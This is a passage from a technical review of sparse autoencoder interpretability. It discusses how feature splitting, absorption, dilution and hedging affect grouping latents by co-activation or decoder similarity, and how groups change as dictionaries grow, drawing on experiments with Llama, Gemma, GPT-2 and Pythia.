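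|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 4 singletons | −0.0025 | −0.33 |
| 5 | 0.31 | 5 singletons | −0.0020 | −0.25 |
| 7 | 0.62 | 1 chain | −0.0014 | −0.17 |
| 10 | 0.81 | 1 chain | −0.0010 | −0.11 |
| 16 | 0.92 | 1 chain | −0.0006 | −0.07 |

A method that groups latents by positive co-activation would leave all of these latents ungrouped. The average correlation in the last column, $-1/(m-1)$, is the lowest possible for $m$ equally variable quantities, yet over ordinary text the latents look unrelated. Counting only tokens where the feature is active would reveal the negative correlation, but that requires already knowing the feature, which regrouping is meant to find.

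More data helps, but rare latents require a lot of it. Two unrelated latents that each fire on one token in a thousand should fire together about once in a million tokens. A count of zero over a million tokens is therefore weak evidence that they are related, since it would happen by chance 37 percent of the time. For an SAE with 65,536 latents, all this rare and unrelated, it would take more than 20 million independent tokens to bring the expected number of pairs that never fire together below one.

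Even with unlimited text, finding that two latents fire together less often than chance is poor evidence that they belong together, because the same is true of latents for unrelated topics. The two-circle data of Engels and colleagues is an extreme example, because latents from different circles could never fire together. If 64 equally common latents had divided the circles without overlap, every pair would have had a phi of −0.016, whether or not both latents came from the same circle. Phi could not then have separated the latents by circle, although decoder clustering could.

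#### Overlap can restore the signal

Co-activation works worst as a grouping signal when latents never overlap. In the perfect reconstruction described earlier, however, the two nearest latents fire at every point, so each latent shares half its firings with each neighbour. For rare latents of equal frequency, phi roughly equals the shared fraction. Neighbours therefore have a phi of about 0.5, and the links between them connect the whole ring even though distant latents never fire together. At the 0.35 threshold Gagvani and colleagues used for their self-driving model, neighbours would have to share just over a third of their firings to be linked.

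Finer splitting makes this overlap less necessary. If only the nearest latent fires at each point, the average squared error is 6 percent of the squared radius with seven latents, 3 percent with ten and 1 percent with sixteen. Using a second latent on a finely split circle therefore improves the reconstruction very little, and if the SAE can activate only a fixed number of latents per input, that slot may be more useful for another feature. The amount of overlap and the success of co-activation clustering thus depend on both the number of latents and how tight the sparsity limit is.

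### What trained SAEs do

Bhalla and colleagues distinguish several ways in which an SAE can represent a multidimensional feature. The simplest is **capture**, in which a small fixed set of latents handles the whole feature. Formally, if the feature occupies $r$ dimensions, there must be a set $S$ of at most $r$ latents such that

$$\Bigl\lVert x-\sum_{i\in S} z_i(x)\,d_i\Bigr\rVert \le \varepsilon$$

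for every point $x$ of the feature, where $\varepsilon$ is the tolerated error. A circle has $r=2$, although a single angle is enough to locate a point on it.

A sparse autoencoder can instead spread the feature over more latents. In the tiling described so far, which Bhalla and colleagues call **shattering**, each latent covers its own region of the feature and the regions hardly overlap. In **dilution**, several latents fire at each point, and the set of active latents changes gradually along the feature. The sets at nearby points overlap heavily, but no group as small as $r$ latents accounts for the whole feature.

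Each arrangement leaves a different pattern in the firings. Bhalla and colleagues describe it with Ising couplings, where the coupling $J_{ab}$ is a fitted number for the direct tendency of latents $a$ and $b$ to fire together or exclude each other, given all the others. For a group $G$ of latents, they average the signs over all pairs:

$$\rho(G)=\frac{1}{\binom{|G|}{2}}\sum_{a<b}\operatorname{sign}(J_{ab})$$

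Captured features should have a small group and a value near +1, while shattered features should have a large group and a value near −1. A large group with a value in between indicates dilution. The definition does not specify exact cut-offs, so the border between shattering and dilution is partly a matter of choice.

Capture affects regrouping in the opposite way to tiling. Two latents with perpendicular decoder directions that always fire together have a cosine of 0 and a phi of 1, so co-activation clustering finds them easily and decoder clustering misses them. Under dilution, latents that cover the same region have positive links, while those in distant regions have negative links. A method that uses only positive links could therefore return several local groups where there should be one. Bhalla and colleagues consider dilution the most troublesome case because it does not produce well-defined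 communities of latents.

#### The same SAE design can do all three

To see what determines the arrangement, Bhalla and colleagues built artificial data from 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres, helices and line segments. Each input was the sum of points from several shapes (four in the evaluation data). They trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents on this data and varied the number of active latents from 3 to 25.

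With very few active latents, the SAEs scattered each shape over latents that it shared with unrelated shapes. With many, they diluted the shapes, because redundant latents fired at each point. They captured the shapes best with about four active latents. There were four shapes, so that is only one active latent per shape on average, and even this setting can't have kept a full set of latents firing together for every shape. The result is useful mainly as a trend, which suggests that changing the sparsity limit alone can change which kind of clustering could work.

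#### The test on Llama

To test for capture, Bhalla and colleagues measured how well a small number of latents could reconstruct each shape. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run inputs that contain the shape through the SAE and record the latent activations.
2. Choose the latent whose decoder direction explains the most variance in the shape, remove what it explains, and repeat until there are $n$ latents.
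3. Set every other latent to zero, keeping the activations that the SAE produced for the chosen ones.
4. Reconstruct the shape and compute the fraction of its variance that the reconstruction explains.

This fraction is the **restricted $R^2$**. If $x^{(j)}$ is a point, $\hat{x}^{(j,n)}$ its reconstruction from $n$ latents and $\bar{x}$ the average point, then

$$R^2(n)=1-\frac{\sum_j\lVert x^{(j)}-\hat{x}^{(j,n)}\rVert^2}{\sum_j\lVert x^{(j)}-\bar{x}\rVert^2}.$$

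A score near 1 at $n=r$ indicates capture. If the score keeps rising as $n$ grows well past $r$, the SAE has spread the shape over more latents than it needs.

Bhalla and colleagues applied the test to layer 19 of Llama 3.1-8B, using SAEs with 32,768 or 65,536 latents. The SAEs came in five designs: the standard one with a sparsity penalty, TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka. To exclude poor reconstructions, they analysed only SAEs that explained more than 85 percent of the variance in the activations. Of the 25 SAEs listed for these designs, 16 met this threshold. The shapes came from prompts about topics such as weekdays, years, ages, temperatures and colours.

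The restricted $R^2$, averaged over shapes and designs, kept rising as latents were added, and levelled off only when there were many more latents than dimensions in each shape. This is good evidence that capture is not the usual arrangement. But an average can hide individual shapes that an SAE did capture, and the score can't distinguish shattering from dilution, since both need many latents. Some of the extra latents may also have represented something else in the prompts. The weekday prompts, for example, varied the time as well as the day.

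#### Weekdays and years

Bhalla and colleagues plotted the activations of individual latents across each shape. Different latents dominated near different days on the weekday circle, much as in the idealised ring. TopK SAEs tended to divide the space among latents by angle, while SAEs with a standard sparsity penalty divided it along straight lines.

The pattern for years was less tidy. Bhalla and colleagues looked at the ten most relevant latents in each SAE. In most SAEs, some of these latents responded to the final digit, peaking every ten years, while others carried information about the decade. So 1987 might activate one latent for years ending in 7 and another for the 1980s. The response curves were smooth and overlapped, and no latent represented the year by itself. They concluded from these responses, the restricted $R^2$ and the mixed signs of the couplings that current SAEs mostly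 dilute such features.

A made-up example shows how little of this structure co-activation would capture. Suppose that years make up 1 percent of tokens and cover one century evenly, with one latent for each final digit and one for each decade. Two digit latents never fire together, and neither do two decade latents. A digit latent and a decade latent fire together on one year in the century, so their phi is 0.10. This association is real, but it is half the lowest threshold that Gagvani and colleagues tried, so all twenty latents would become singletons. Decoder clustering might do no better if the model represents digits and decades in different directions.

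The twenty latents also may not belong in one group. In this example, the final digit is statistically independent of the decade. If the model also represents the two along separate axes, Engels and colleagues would count "year" as separable and treat it as two features.

Features can still split when multidimensional units replace single latents. In *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)*, Chang and Krutsylo (2026) work with a relative of the SAE that switches whole groups of directions on and off together. They cite an analysis by Jerpelea and Ananthram in which known factors in artificial data split across groups, and some pairs of groups held complementary parts of the same factor.

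### Is splitting harmful?

Feature splitting may not be a problem for many purposes. Chanin and colleagues argue that either one latent for "starts with L" or separate latents for upper and lower case may be more useful, depending on the task.

However, clustering by co-activation alone would not group the two L latents. A token begins with either an uppercase or a lowercase letter, so if both latents are accurate, they never fire on the same token and their phi is slightly negative. This method can therefore miss a split that a person would easily understand.

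Splitting can also leave the geometry intact. Bhalla and colleagues compared SAEs of different designs and found that their decoder directions matched poorly, as did their activations on random text. On inputs from only one particular shape, however, the activations matched well. The SAEs seem to preserve the same shape but divide it among different latents. This supports the idea that there is a stable shape for regrouping to recover, although the researchers had already sorted the inputs by shape before making the comparison.

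Chanin and colleagues' view that split latents are easy to identify is more doubtful. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, tested public SAEs for Llama 3.1 and had difficulty telling thematically similar latents apart. They point out that SAE training doesn't limit how similar two latents may be, so each can have a sensible description while the distinction between them remains unclear. Splitting isn't the only source of similar latents, and their study is an initial stress test of selected examples. Still, it suggests that the L pair may be unusually easy to tell apart, since capitalization is simple to check and few splits have such an obvious dividing line.

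## How does absorption separate a general latent from its group?

A group can contain a general latent as well as narrow ones. A weekday group, for instance, might have a latent for "some day of the week" as well as one for each day. When a narrow latent absorbs the general one, co-activation no longer links the two, but their decoder directions become more similar. In simple artificial cases, this added similarity is enough to keep the pair in one cluster. It is probably far too small in the language-model case that Chanin and colleagues examined most closely, so the general latent could drop out of its group whether latents are grouped by co-activation or by decoder similarity.

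### One latent instead of two

Chanin and colleagues trace absorption to the sparsity penalty and prove, for a simple case, that it lowers the loss. Take a parent feature with direction $f_1$ and a child with direction $f_2$, both of length 1 and at right angles. The child never appears without the parent, so an input contains $f_1$ alone, $f_1+f_2$, or neither. A number $\delta$ between 0 and 1 sets the degree of absorption. The general latent (1) and the specific latent (2) have these encoder and decoder directions, with no offsets:

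$$e_1 = f_1-\delta f_2,\quad e_2=f_2,\qquad d_1=f_1,\quad d_2=f_2+\delta f_1$$

When only the parent is present, the general latent fires at 1 and the specific latent stays off, which rebuilds $f_1$. When both features are present, the general latent fires at $1-\delta$ and the specific latent at 1:

$$(1-\delta)f_1+(f_2+\delta f_1)=f_1+f_2$$

The reconstruction is perfect for every $\delta$, so only the penalty can favour one value over another. If both features occur together with probability $p_{11}$ and the parent occurs alone with probability $p_{10}$, the average sum of activations is

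$$p_{11}(2-\delta)+p_{10}.$$

This falls as $\delta$ rises and is lowest at $\delta=1$, where the general latent is completely inactive whenever the child is present. The proof compares only solutions of this form, so it shows that training encourages absorption but not that absorption must occur.

In the proof, $d_2$ also grows longer as it absorbs more, but many SAEs fix every decoder direction at length 1. The specific latent then has to activate more strongly to compensate. Absorption still lowers the sparsity penalty, but by less, because the sum of activations on inputs with both features falls from 2 to 1.41 instead of to 1.

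Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, allow the two features to differ in strength. If the parent is $c$ times as strong as the child wherever both occur, the absorbing latent writes

$$d_{\text{abs}}=\frac{d_{\text{specific}}+c\,d_{\text{general}}}{\sqrt{1+c^2}}$$

and the sum of activations drops from $1+c$ to $\sqrt{1+c^2}$ for each unit of the child. When the features are equally strong, this saves 59 percent of what the general latent would have cost on those inputs. When the parent is only 0.12 times as strong, it saves 94 percent. So absorption recovers most of the parent's cost in exactly the cases where it changes the specific latent's direction least, and those are the hardest to notice from decoder directions.

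Chanin and colleagues checked the argument by training an SAE with four latents on four artificial features at right angles to each other. One feature was active on 25 percent of inputs and the others on 5 percent each, all with strength 1. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered each of them exactly. They then made a single change, letting one of the 5 percent features (the child) occur only alongside the 25 percent feature (the parent). The general latent still wrote the parent's direction, but it stayed off whenever the child was present, and the child's latent wrote a mixture of both directions. The latents for the other two features were unaffected.

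The same pattern appeared in a batch TopK SAE, which limits the average number of active latents over a batch of inputs. Of the twelve features in this test, the parent was active on 40 percent of inputs, the child on 60 percent of those, and the other ten on 15 percent each. That is an average of 2.14 active features per input, but the SAE was limited to two latents. Absorbing the parent reduces the average number of latents needed to 1.90, just within the limit.

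### What the toy implies for grouping

Chanin and colleagues did not cluster any latents, so the effect on grouping has to be derived from the toy's firing rates and directions. For the parent and child in the four-feature case, it looks like this:

| | Without absorption | With full absorption |
|---|---|---|
| General latent fires | 25% | 20% |
| Specific latent fires | 5% | 5% |
| Both fire | 5% | 0% |
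| Phi | 0.40 | −0.11 |
| Jaccard | 0.20 | 0 |
| Normalised mutual information | 0.22 | 0.04 |
| Decoder cosine | 0 | 0.71 |

At the phi threshold of 0.35 that Gagvani and colleagues used, only the healthy pair is linked. At a cosine threshold of 0.5, only the absorbed pair is. Absorption thus removes a co-activation link that reflects a real dependence between the features, and adds a decoder-similarity link between features that the model represents in orthogonal directions. Suvorikova and colleagues prove that the two kinds of similarity can disagree even in SAEs that reconstruct perfectly. In such SAEs, two latents can have a decoder cosine of 1 and never fire together, or a cosine of 0 and always fire in proportion.

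Absorption also makes sibling latents more similar to each other. Suppose two children with unrelated directions each absorb the same parent in equal parts. The parent then accounts for half of each direction's squared length, so the siblings' cosine rises from 0 to 0.5, right at the threshold. Even if their cosine falls just below the threshold, each has a cosine of 0.71 with the general latent, so a method based on connected components puts all three in one cluster. Decoder clustering can therefore group a general latent with its children even though co-activation separates it from them.

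That depends on the general latent remaining in the dictionary. Five children that never overlap and each cover 5 percent of inputs would together cover the parent's full 25 percent. If all five absorb the parent, the general latent never fires. Researchers who discard inactive latents would then lose the hub, and could group the siblings only by their cosines of 0.5 with one another.

If only some children absorb the parent, co-activation separates them from the rest of the family. Suppose that one child absorbs it, while another, also active on 5 percent of inputs but never at the same time as the first, has an ordinary latent. The general latent now fires on 20 percent of inputs. Its phi with the absorbing latent is −0.11, but its phi with the ordinary one rises from 0.40 to 0.46, because the second child now accounts for a larger share of the general latent's firings. The general latent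 still has a partner, so it isn't a singleton, and nothing about the group indicates that a member is missing.

The effect of absorption on a multidimensional feature depends largely on what its latents absorb. In the idealised weekday ring, absorbing the unrelated parent "starts with M" separated "Monday" from its neighbours. If all seven latents instead absorbed an equal amount of a shared "day of the week" direction, at right angles to the ring, the cosine between neighbouring days would rise from 0.62 to 0.81, and between the most distant days from −0.90 to 0.05. The general weekday latent would have a cosine of 0.71 with every day. Decoder clustering would then group all eight latents together, more securely than before, but co-activation clustering would leave out the general latent because it would not activate on any weekday.

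### Partial absorption

Sometimes the general latent still fires alongside the specific latent, but weakly. Chanin and colleagues call this **partial absorption**, and they produced it in the toy model in two ways.

In one version, the parent's strength varied around 1. The specific latent writes only one direction, so it can only supply parent and child in a fixed ratio, and the general latent supplies the rest of the parent. With both features at strength 1, the specific latent fired at 1.27 and the general latent at 0.22. When the parent dropped to 0.90, the general latent fell to 0.12, and at 0.75 it was off. In the other version, the parent's strength was constant, but the child appeared without the parent 5 percent of the time. The specific latent absorbed less of the parent in this version. With both features present, it fired at 1.05 and the general latent fired at 0.67.

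The decoder cosines follow from these activations if the directions have length 1. A specific latent that fires at 1.27 to supply a child of strength 1 must have a component of 0.79 along the child, and therefore 0.62 along the parent. The same calculation gives 0.31 for the other version. Phi depends on how often the general latent shuts off completely. When the parent's strength varies, this happens whenever it falls below about 0.78, which is roughly a quarter of the time if the strength has a bell-shaped distribution with the stated variance of 0.1.

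| Toy case | Phi | Decoder cosine |
|---|---|---|
| No absorption | 0.40 | 0 |
| Partial, child sometimes occurs alone | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Partial, parent varies in strength | 0.28 | 0.62 |
| Full absorption | −0.11 | 0.71 |

Partial absorption therefore does little harm to grouping by phi, which counts a firing of 0.12 the same as a firing of 1. It would have a much larger effect on a measure that depends on activation strength. Suvorikova and colleagues use such a measure, which averages the product of the two latents' activations and rescales it to lie between 0 and 1. In the case with varying strength, this measure would fall from a little over 0.4 to a little over 0.1.

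### The "short" latent

The cosine of 0.71 in the toy example assumes that parent and child are equally strong. The real example of "short" is quite different. It comes from a Gemma Scope SAE on layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B, with about 16,000 latents, of which 59 are active on an average token. Although the general latent for "starts with S" doesn't fire on "short", it is a good classifier, with an F1 score of 0.81 (a combination of precision and recall, where 1 is perfect).

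To test whether the "short" latent supplies the first letter, Chanin and colleagues prompted the model to name the word's first letter and switched off the SAE's latents one at a time. They measured the logit of the correct letter minus the average logit of the other letters. Switching off the "short" latent lowered this score by more than 6, while no other latent changed it by as much as 0.5. When they removed the "starts with S" direction from the latent's contribution and repeated the test, the large effect disappeared. This is strong causal evidence that the model gets the first letter from the absorbed component and not from something else in the same latent.

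That component is small. Chanin and colleagues estimated the "starts with S" direction with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations. The "short" latent's decoder direction has a cosine of only 0.12 with the probe, about a fifth of the general latent's. But the "short" latent fires about five times as strongly (presumably compared with the general latent on other words, since the general latent is off here), so it contributes a similar amount of the direction.

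Chanin and colleagues report that the "short" latent has a cosine of 0.12 with the probe, but they do not report its cosine with the general latent. That cosine would be about 0.07 if the rest of each latent's direction is unrelated to the other's, and it could be higher if the directions share something besides the first letter. But nothing suggests a value near 0.5, the threshold that Engels and colleagues and *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* both used for Mistral 7B. Most of the absorbing latents that Chanin and colleagues detected had a similar probe cosine, between 0.05 and 0.15. Sharing a first letter would add only about 0.02 to the cosine between two latents at the top of that range, so it would not make them cluster either.

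At such values the general latent may become a singleton under both signals. Taking the larger of cosine and Jaccard similarity, as Engels and colleagues suggest, would keep the toy pair together because its cosine is 0.71. It would not keep "starts with S" and "short" together, because both similarities are low.

How much of this is absorption's fault is less clear. When a child with probability $q$ occurs only with a parent of probability $p$, a pair of perfect latents has

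$$\phi=\sqrt{\frac{q\,(1-p)}{p\,(1-q)}}.$$

Suppose one token in ten starts with S and one in ten thousand is a form of "short". Phi between the two latents is then 0.03 without absorption and about −0.003 with it. Even without absorption, no threshold in use would link them. For rare features, phi is roughly the square root of the fraction of the parent's occurrences that the child accounts for, so the child needs about 4 percent of them to pass a threshold of 0.20 and 12 percent to pass 0.35. A general latent whose children are all single words could therefore be a singleton under co-activation even in a perfect SAE.

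Absorption weakens co-activation more when the children are few and large. If the seven weekdays are equally common, each accounts for a seventh of the parent's occurrences and has a phi of about 0.38 with a healthy general latent. That is enough for a link at a threshold of 0.35, but absorption removes the link. A wider window might restore it if only some weekdays absorb the parent, since the general latent would still fire on the others. A wider window would not help with "starts with S", because a block of 256 tokens almost always contains a word that starts with S. The general latent would fire in practically every block, so its firing would carry no information about "short".

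### How common absorption is

Chanin and colleagues measure absorption on the first-letter task as follows:

1. Find the latents that best predict a letter, adding another only if it raises the F1 score by more than 0.03. This keeps ordinary splits, such as upper-case and lower-case "L", from counting as absorption.
2. Collect the tokens on which all these latents are silent although the linear probe identifies the letter correctly.
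3. Estimate how much each active latent contributes to the model's answer on those tokens, using up to 200 of them per letter.
4. Count a token as absorbed if the most important latent has a probe cosine above 0.025 and its effect exceeds that of the next latent by at least 1.

The **absorption rate** is the number of absorbed tokens divided by the number of tokens that the probe classifies correctly. Chanin and colleagues chose the cut-offs by inspecting examples and report that a range of other values gives similar results. They consider the rate an underestimate because it excludes partial absorption and cases in which several latents share the parent's direction. The measure also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B. By then the model has moved the letter information to a later token, so switching off latents on the original word has little effect.

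Absorption appeared in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope and smaller numbers for Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, some with a sparsity penalty and some with TopK. The rate was higher in sparser SAEs and in wider ones. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in TopK SAEs with about 65,000 latents, the rate was 22 to 32 percent with 20 to 40 active latents per token and at most 2.4 percent with 160 or more. How much absorption disturbs regrouping may therefore depend heavily on which SAE a researcher picks.

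An absorption rate of 30 percent can be spread across many latents. In one of these 65,000-latent SAEs, with 40 active latents per token, Zhang, Lin and colleagues found about 79 absorbing latents for each letter. It took 26 of them to account for half of the absorbed tokens. Most represented a word or word stem, often together with its translations, such as "home", "hogar" and "zuhause". The general latent therefore has many weak links like its link to "short", and either measure would detect few of them.

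A general latent can fail to fire for reasons other than absorption. Across all the SAEs that Zhang, Lin and colleagues studied, only 19 percent of the tokens that a letter's latent missed were absorbed. Many of the others were non-English words whose first letter the model represents weakly. For example, the "b" latent missed 84 Indonesian verbs beginning with "ber-", but another latent had absorbed the letter on only one of them. A low co-activation score for a general latent is therefore not a reliable sign of absorption.

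### Whether absorbing latents are children

The explanation so far assumes that the absorbing latent represents a child of the general feature. Zhang, Lin and colleagues dispute this. They examined 7,067 absorbing latents in 31 SAEs and found none that fired only where the general latent fired. That result nearly follows from the definition, since a latent counts as absorbing only if it fires where the general latent is silent. They also found that about half of the tokens on which absorbing latents fire do not begin with the letter, which is a stronger challenge to the assumption.

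The main example is a small TopK SAE with about 4,000 latents. Its general latent for "s" missed 682 of the test tokens that begin with the letter, and one other latent absorbed 306 of these. That latent fires on the letters "st" anywhere in a token, including "isStatic" and "RestController", and only 56 percent of its tokens start with "s". So "st" overlaps with "starts with S" but is not a child of it, and where the two overlap, the SAE uses the more specific one.

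The proof does not cover this case, because it requires that the child never occur alone. In the toy, letting the child occur alone just 5 percent of the time weakened absorption considerably. The "st" latent occurs without the parent far more often, yet the general latent was off on all 306 tokens. TopK may be part of the reason, since it lets only a limited number of latents fire at once. Zhang, Lin and colleagues looked at tokens on which a specific latent fired and the general one did not. In TopK SAEs with 20 active latents, the general latent's input was still positive on 85 to 96 percent of these tokens, compared with 2 to 12 percent for a random latent. The general latent was off because other latents were stronger, whereas the encoder in the proof cancels its input completely. The firing record is the same in both cases, so co-activation cannot distinguish them.

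If absorbing latents often represent overlapping features, some of the links that co-activation loses may not belong in a group. For example, "anywhere st" and "starts with S" share inputs, but neither is part of the other. Grouping by decoder similarity could add such links. Zhang, Lin and colleagues list a cosine of 0.48 for the "st" latent, apparently with the direction for the letter. This is four times the value for "short" and just under the usual threshold, so a slightly lower threshold might join two features that merely overlap.

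### The nearest thing to a direct test

No published experiment appears to measure how many groups clustering recovers as absorption increases. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) come closest in *HiPACE*, which studies families such as "fruit", with "apple", "banana" and "pear" as children. However, they use "absorption" for a different outcome, in which the children collapse into one shared parent direction.

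In their model, each child writes the parent's direction plus $\alpha$ times a direction of its own. An SAE can give every child a latent or represent the whole family with a single parent latent. If $k$ children are active at once, separate latents reconstruct the input exactly but cost $\lambda k$, where $\lambda$ is now the price of each active latent regardless of its strength. The single latent costs $\lambda$ and leaves an error of $\alpha^2k$, so it is cheaper when

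$$\lambda\ge\frac{\alpha^2k}{k-1}.$$

The child latents in this model have the same form as latents that have fully absorbed their parent. At $\alpha=1$, any two of them have a cosine of 0.5, as in the toy model with two siblings. Past the boundary, the child latents disappear and only the parent latent remains. A clustering algorithm would correctly return it as a singleton, because the dictionary no longer contains anything to group it with.

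Zhang, Yuan and colleagues looked for signs of this in Pythia-160m, a small language model, using public TopK SAEs and families of nouns from WordNet, a database of word meanings. For each family, they estimated a semantic direction from the model's activations and calculated how much better the SAE's decoder directions matched it for the parent than for the average child. This gap followed the order their theory predicts. On families they had not used to develop the measure, the correlation was −0.61 in layer 6 and −0.91 in layer 11 after controlling for family size. Random sets of children produced weaker correlations.

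The result supports the idea that decoder directions reflect family structure, but it does not show whether clustering would find the families. A parent can match a family's direction better than its children do even when every cosine between the latents is below the threshold. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues also added parent and child directions to the model's activations in layer 6. Both raised the model's scores for the parent category by about the same amount, as one would expect if the children's directions contain the parent's. But they could not trace the effect to a particular latent, and they describe it as belonging to the family's subspace as a whole.

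## What happens to the groups as the dictionary grows?

Researchers choose the dictionary size, so a group that stands for a feature of the model should survive when someone trains a larger SAE on the same activations. But groups can change for at least four reasons. A wider SAE can pick up features that the narrower one missed. It can split a latent into several narrower ones. Its specific latents can absorb more of the general ones. And it can undo hedging, the defect in which the narrower SAE merged correlated features into one latent for lack of room.

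| Change | Effect on a group's members | Effect on the subspace the group spans |
|---|---|---|
| New features appear | New latents join the group or form their own | Gains dimensions if the new latents join |
| A latent splits | Several latents replace one | Stays the same if they only tile it, grows if each also writes something of its own |
| Absorption spreads | The general latent may drop out | Stays the same while the general latent is in the group, usually loses a dimension when it leaves |
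| Hedging comes undone | Separate latents replace a merged one, perhaps in different groups | The old direction turns, and the new latent adds another |

These effects follow from the geometry of the decoder directions. The experiments on dictionary width measured latents, not clusters, so their implications for groups are mostly inferred.

### New latents and refined ones

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) introduces stitching, a way to tell new features from refined old ones. Stitching adds a latent from a larger SAE to a smaller one and measures the change in reconstruction error. If the error falls, the latent is *novel*, meaning it carries information that the smaller SAE lacked. If the error rises, it is a *reconstruction* latent, which duplicates information the smaller SAE already had and can replace similar latents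 there.

They trained eight SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 latents, and repeated the test on two Gemma Scope SAEs. Trying every combination would have taken too long, so they used a shortcut to sort the latents. In GPT-2, a latent counts as novel if its decoder cosine similarity with every latent in the smaller SAE is below 0.7.

When the dictionary grew from 768 to 1,536 latents, 657 of the larger SAE's latents (43 percent) had no close counterpart in the smaller one. Adding these novel latents to the smaller SAE cut its error by almost 10 percent, roughly half the reduction that the full larger SAE achieves. One of the novel latents fires on "make sure", and its nearest counterparts have a cosine similarity of about 0.3. On text where this latent fires, the smaller SAE's error was 22 percent higher than elsewhere, while the larger SAE's was 13 percent higher.

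A cluster for chemical elements might gain members because the smaller dictionary had no latents for some elements. This kind of growth is harmless for regrouping. The cluster would look the same if an existing element latent had split instead, but stitching could distinguish the two cases, because adding the extra latents to the smaller SAE lowers its reconstruction error only if they carry new information.

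### Latents that combine older ones

Leask and colleagues found that some reconstruction latents closely match several latents in the smaller SAE, which suggests that the larger SAE has combined them. A latent in a large dictionary may therefore have several ancestors, which wouldn't happen if latents only split. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with a made-up network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE might learn six latents, two of which fire on a blue square. A larger one might learn nine, one for each combination, which the sparsity penalty favours because only one has to fire.

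Clustering by decoder direction groups the two dictionaries very differently. If the six original directions are at right angles, they form six singletons. Among the nine combinations, any two that share a colour or a shape have a cosine of 0.5, so a threshold slightly below that joins all nine into one cluster. But the nine directions still span five of the original six dimensions, and the data have no component along the remaining one because every input has exactly one colour and one shape.

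Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations in a real dictionary by training a *meta-SAE*, an SAE whose inputs are the decoder directions of another SAE. They trained it on the 49,152 directions of a GPT-2 SAE and gave it 2,304 latents, with an average of four active per direction. The meta-SAE decomposed the latent for Albert Einstein into components for science, famous people, Germany, space, electricity and words with a capital E. These components resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size, and replacing them with those latents made the meta-SAE only slightly less accurate.

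The decompositions are informative but far from complete, accounting for 55 percent of the variance in the decoder directions. Given a description of a latent's components, a language model picked the right latent from five options 73 percent of the time, but the test was fairly easy because the wrong options were random latents. Still, if the Einstein latent shares a direction with both the science latents and the German ones, a method that assigns each latent to one group has to leave out a real connection. Which connection it keeps may depend on the neighbours that exist at a given dictionary width.

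### How far splitting can go

The best-known case of repeated splitting comes from Anthropic's SAEs for the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) reported one "San Francisco" latent in a dictionary of 1 million, two in a dictionary of 4 million, and eleven in a dictionary of 34 million.

Splits like this are hard to follow by matching latents one to one. Suvorikova and colleagues work out the idealised case, in which the pieces share the old latent's decoder direction and divide its inputs without overlap. If a piece accounts for a share $s$ of the old latent's total squared activation, its activation similarity with the old latent is $\sqrt{s}$, which is 0.71 for each of two equal pieces and 0.30 for each of eleven. A rule that requires a similarity of 0.7 would therefore match the old latent to each of two equal pieces but to none of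 eleven, even though the wider SAE represents everything the narrow one did.

Whether the groups for continuous features keep growing depends on how quickly their loss levels off. In the allocation model of Michaud and colleagues, the $i$-th most common feature occurs with a frequency proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and $n$ latents reduce its loss to $n^{-\beta}$. If $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, the number of features found grows in proportion to the dictionary size $N$. If $\beta$ is smaller, it grows only as

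$$N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}.$$

With $\alpha=0.5$ and $\beta=0.05$, a dictionary ten times as large finds only five times as many features, and the average number of latents per feature doubles.

It isn't clear which case applies to real SAEs. Michaud and colleagues measured a $\beta$ of about 0.05 for hollow spheres of six to eight dimensions. When the points also varied in their distance from the centre, the loss levelled off at about $2d$ latents for a $d$-dimensional feature, probably because the SAE used two opposite latents for each dimension. Decoder clustering would then leave the four latents of a two-dimensional feature as singletons, and a larger dictionary would not help.

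Estimates of $\alpha$ are less reliable. In two Gemma Scope SAEs, latent firing frequency fell with rank at slopes of −0.57 and −0.74 on logarithmic axes. Michaud and colleagues take this to suggest an $\alpha$ of about 0.5 to 0.7. By their formula, however, the slope should equal $-(1+\alpha)$, which would make $\alpha$ negative, the harmless case. They also warn that splitting and absorption distort latent frequencies, so neither estimate is strong evidence.

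They found little crowding among decoder directions in Gemma Scope. Some SAEs had between 10 and 100 latents with a cosine similarity above 0.97 to their nearest neighbour. They checked one SAE with about 262,000 latents, and the nearest neighbour of each such latent was dead, meaning that it never fired in over 250 million tokens. Nearest-neighbour clustering could waste edges on these pairs unless researchers remove dead latents first.

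### Hedging in narrow dictionaries

*Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) began by studying hedging in artificial data. The simplest test had two features at right angles and an SAE with one latent. Feature 1 was active on 25 percent of inputs. When feature 2 was a child of feature 1, active on a fifth of feature 1's inputs and no others, the latent's direction contained about a quarter as much of feature 2 as of feature 1.

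A short calculation explains most of this. Suppose the latent fires at a constant strength whenever feature 1 is present. The decoder's offset then supplies the average of whatever is present when the latent is off, and the direction that minimises the error is proportional to

$$f_1+\bigl[P(f_2\mid f_1)-P(f_2\mid \text{not } f_1)\bigr]\,f_2 .$$

For the parent and child, the bracketed term is 0.2. The trained SAE mixed in slightly more than that, probably because its encoder also responds to feature 2. When the features are independent, the term is zero, and the trained SAE learned feature 1 cleanly. When they tend to exclude each other, the term is negative, and the SAE learned a negative component. A stronger sparsity penalty removed the mixing only when the features were positively correlated and each could also occur without the other.

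Hedging can create groups that a wider dictionary then breaks up. Suppose two unrelated latents each mix in the same 16 missing features, each at a quarter of the strength of the latent's own feature. Their cosine rises from 0 to 0.5, enough to group them at a commonly used threshold. Once the SAE has room for those 16 features, the two latents can drop them, and their cosine returns to 0. The group then breaks up, which is an improvement because the latents' own features are unrelated.

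To measure hedging in language models, Chanin and colleagues used SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B:

1. Train an SAE on 250 million tokens.
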